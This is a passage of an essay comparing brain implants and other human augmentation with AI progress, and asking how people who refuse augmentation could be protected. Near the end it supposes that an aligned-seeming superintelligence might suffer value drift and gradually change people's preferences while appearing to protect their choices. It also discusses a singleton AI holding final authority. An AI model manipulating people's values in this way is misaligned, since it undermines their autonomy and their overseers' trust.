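A more encouraging result comes from the neuroscientist Vivienne Ming, who in 2025 had teams of students at Berkeley use AI to forecast events listed on the betting exchange Polymarket. According to Fortune's *AI's cyborg problem* (2026), most students simply submitted the AI's answer. Among those who wore brain monitors, a type of brain activity that Ming associates with mental effort fell by about 40 per cent when they did this. A second group used the AI to confirm what they already believed, and did worse than the AI alone. A small third group, whom Ming calls cyborgs, followed hunches, let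 the AI correct them with evidence and then tried again. They did better than the best individual people and the best AI models in the study, and roughly matched the betting market.

Ming estimates that only 5 to 10 per cent of people can work like this. Curiosity, humility about one's own opinions, quick reasoning and skill at taking other people's perspectives predicted success, while the quality of the AI model hardly mattered. The finding suggests that people could still add something in 2025, at least on questions whose answers nobody could look up. But students with these traits may simply have been better forecasters, and matching the market is worth less commercially than it sounds, because anyone can see the market price for free. AI has also improved a great deal since then.

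The study also counts against Musk's diagnosis. Ming's cyborgs communicated with the AI without implants. The other students had the same connection but gained little or nothing from it, so bandwidth was not their problem.

The one other thing people contribute is knowledge of what they want. An AI that designs better bridges than the engineer still has to learn from somebody whether the town would rather have a cheap bridge or a beautiful one. Even this advantage would shrink if someone built the detailed model of human values that might otherwise help her, because the better it predicted her answers, the less anyone would need to wait for them. She could still have the right to decide, but she would need a law or an agreement to protect it, because it would no longer make her more productive.

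### Which is likely to come first

Implants are improving, but from a low level. The handwriting implant that set a record in 2021 produced 90 characters a minute. According to Blackwell (2026), in March 2026 a paralysed man typed 22 words a minute, or about 110 characters, by imagining that he was tapping keys. That is 22 per cent faster than the 2021 record. Implants that decode attempted speech are faster, and one had reached 62 words a minute by 2023, about half the speed of an expert typist. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes these implants and the self-adjusting brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease as early forms of what AI-assisted implants will do. These devices restore lost abilities but don't give healthy people new ones.

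Paradromics reports in *Think Fast* that its device reaches more than 200 bits per second, over 20 times the figure it gives for Neuralink's first results. That figure measures how much the hardware can transmit. By Jiang's reasoning, a person using the device to express herself would communicate far more slowly.

AI has clearly moved much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in March 2025 that the length of software task a model could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the pace has since increased. Even at the old rate, five years brings about 8.6 doublings, or a 380-fold increase. That figure can't be compared exactly with the 22 per cent, because one measures task length and the other words per minute.

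Money can't easily close the gap. A company can replace an AI model within months, whereas a new implant needs surgery and years of trials with willing volunteers. Regulators accept some risk for people who can't move or speak, but will presumably accept less for a healthy engineer who wants to think faster. Gene editing is slower still, since an edited embryo needs about 20 years to become a researcher. An implant could connect to new AI models as they came out, but then the outside model would provide most of the extra intelligence, and people without implants could use it too.

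Even on Kurzweil's timetable, human-level AI comes before brains connect to the cloud. So radical augmentation will probably arrive only after superintelligence, if it arrives at all. AI might speed up research on the brain, but an AI clever enough to solve the problems of brain surgery would probably also be good at improving AI, which doesn't require operating on patients. Augmentation could come first if AI progress stalled, or if governments stopped it for decades, as supporters of augmenting alignment researchers hope. Drugs and simple implants might come earlier, but they wouldn't let anybody keep pace with a superintelligence.

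If this is right, the engineer's tenth implant would come too late to keep her ahead of AI, as Scott Alexander expected. She might still compete with other people, and that competition should worry her more than the one with AI that Musk describes. But whether unaugmented people could live decently would depend mostly on how the AIs behaved and who controlled them.

### Keeping refusal affordable

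Bostrom's remedy for runaway competition is a singleton, one authority with the final say over the world. It could be a democratic world government or a powerful AI. It would have to be able to stop the most efficient minds from taking over, but it wouldn't have to manage everyone's life. It could tax minds that profited from abandoning consciousness or leisure and subsidise those that kept them. In the earlier calculation, a tax that cancelled the 10 per cent advantage would hold the minority at 1 per cent of the total indefinitely. The singleton would have to exist before that minority grew strong enough to refuse to pay.

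The obvious danger of a singleton is that a bad one might be impossible to remove. Sotala doubts that a good one is achievable. In the LessWrong discussion he said that if AI improves very suddenly, its builders must take great care over safety and also finish first, and these aims conflict. If it improves slowly, many AIs will compete, and the pressure he fears will apply to them. One reader, a programmer, thought some singleton would appear anyway, because once minds can multiply on any computer, killing a computer's owner becomes a quick way to reproduce, and no balance of power could survive that. On this view people can only influence which singleton they get. Another reader wondered whether a singleton would last.

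More limited agreements could help with milder pressures. Suppose two engineers would both rather stay as they are, but each would lose her clients if only the other had an implant. Each may then get one to protect herself, leaving both worse off than if a rule had forbidden implants. Sports authorities ban drugs for this reason. Such rules work when they cover all the relevant competitors and cheating is easy to detect. They would work badly against a country that gained a military advantage by ignoring them.

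A critic in The New Atlantis finds the claim that "they" will do it if "we" don't a thin argument for ending biological humanity. The essay recalls Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people destroy most of their machines to avoid being replaced. The critic's moral point is fair, since a terrible thing doesn't become good because someone else may do it. But Sotala was making a prediction, not a recommendation. The Erewhonians also had the advantage of living in a remote country behind high mountains, with no rivals nearby.

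A community can be protected without mountains. The Amish, a Christian group who restrict their use of modern technology, number about 400,000 in North America, and their population doubles roughly every 20 years. They have survived despite being much less powerful than their neighbours. Like the RNA that kept its genes inside the droplets, they live partly apart from the general competition. They also depend on the surrounding society to respect their property and customs. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. A human community among posthumans would need the same tolerance from beings who might want its land and energy, and it would be far less able than the Amish to defend itself if they changed their minds.

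A superintelligent AI that reliably cared about people could guarantee that tolerance and remove the economic reason for having implants. If machines did nearly all productive work and everyone had a share of the proceeds, an augmented engineer would earn no more than an ordinary one, since nobody would need to hire either. This would protect the choice better than any agreement among people who still had to compete for a living. But somebody would have to solve alignment first, and the AI would also have to avoid the kind of value drift that Dearnaley describes. Otherwise it might protect people's freedom to refuse implants while gradually changing them until they no longer wanted to refuse.

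Even then, people would still compete for admiration and for one another's company. The engineer might have all the money she needed but be unable to follow what her friends with implants talked about. No tax or guaranteed income would change that, though it would help if enough other people had also refused implants.
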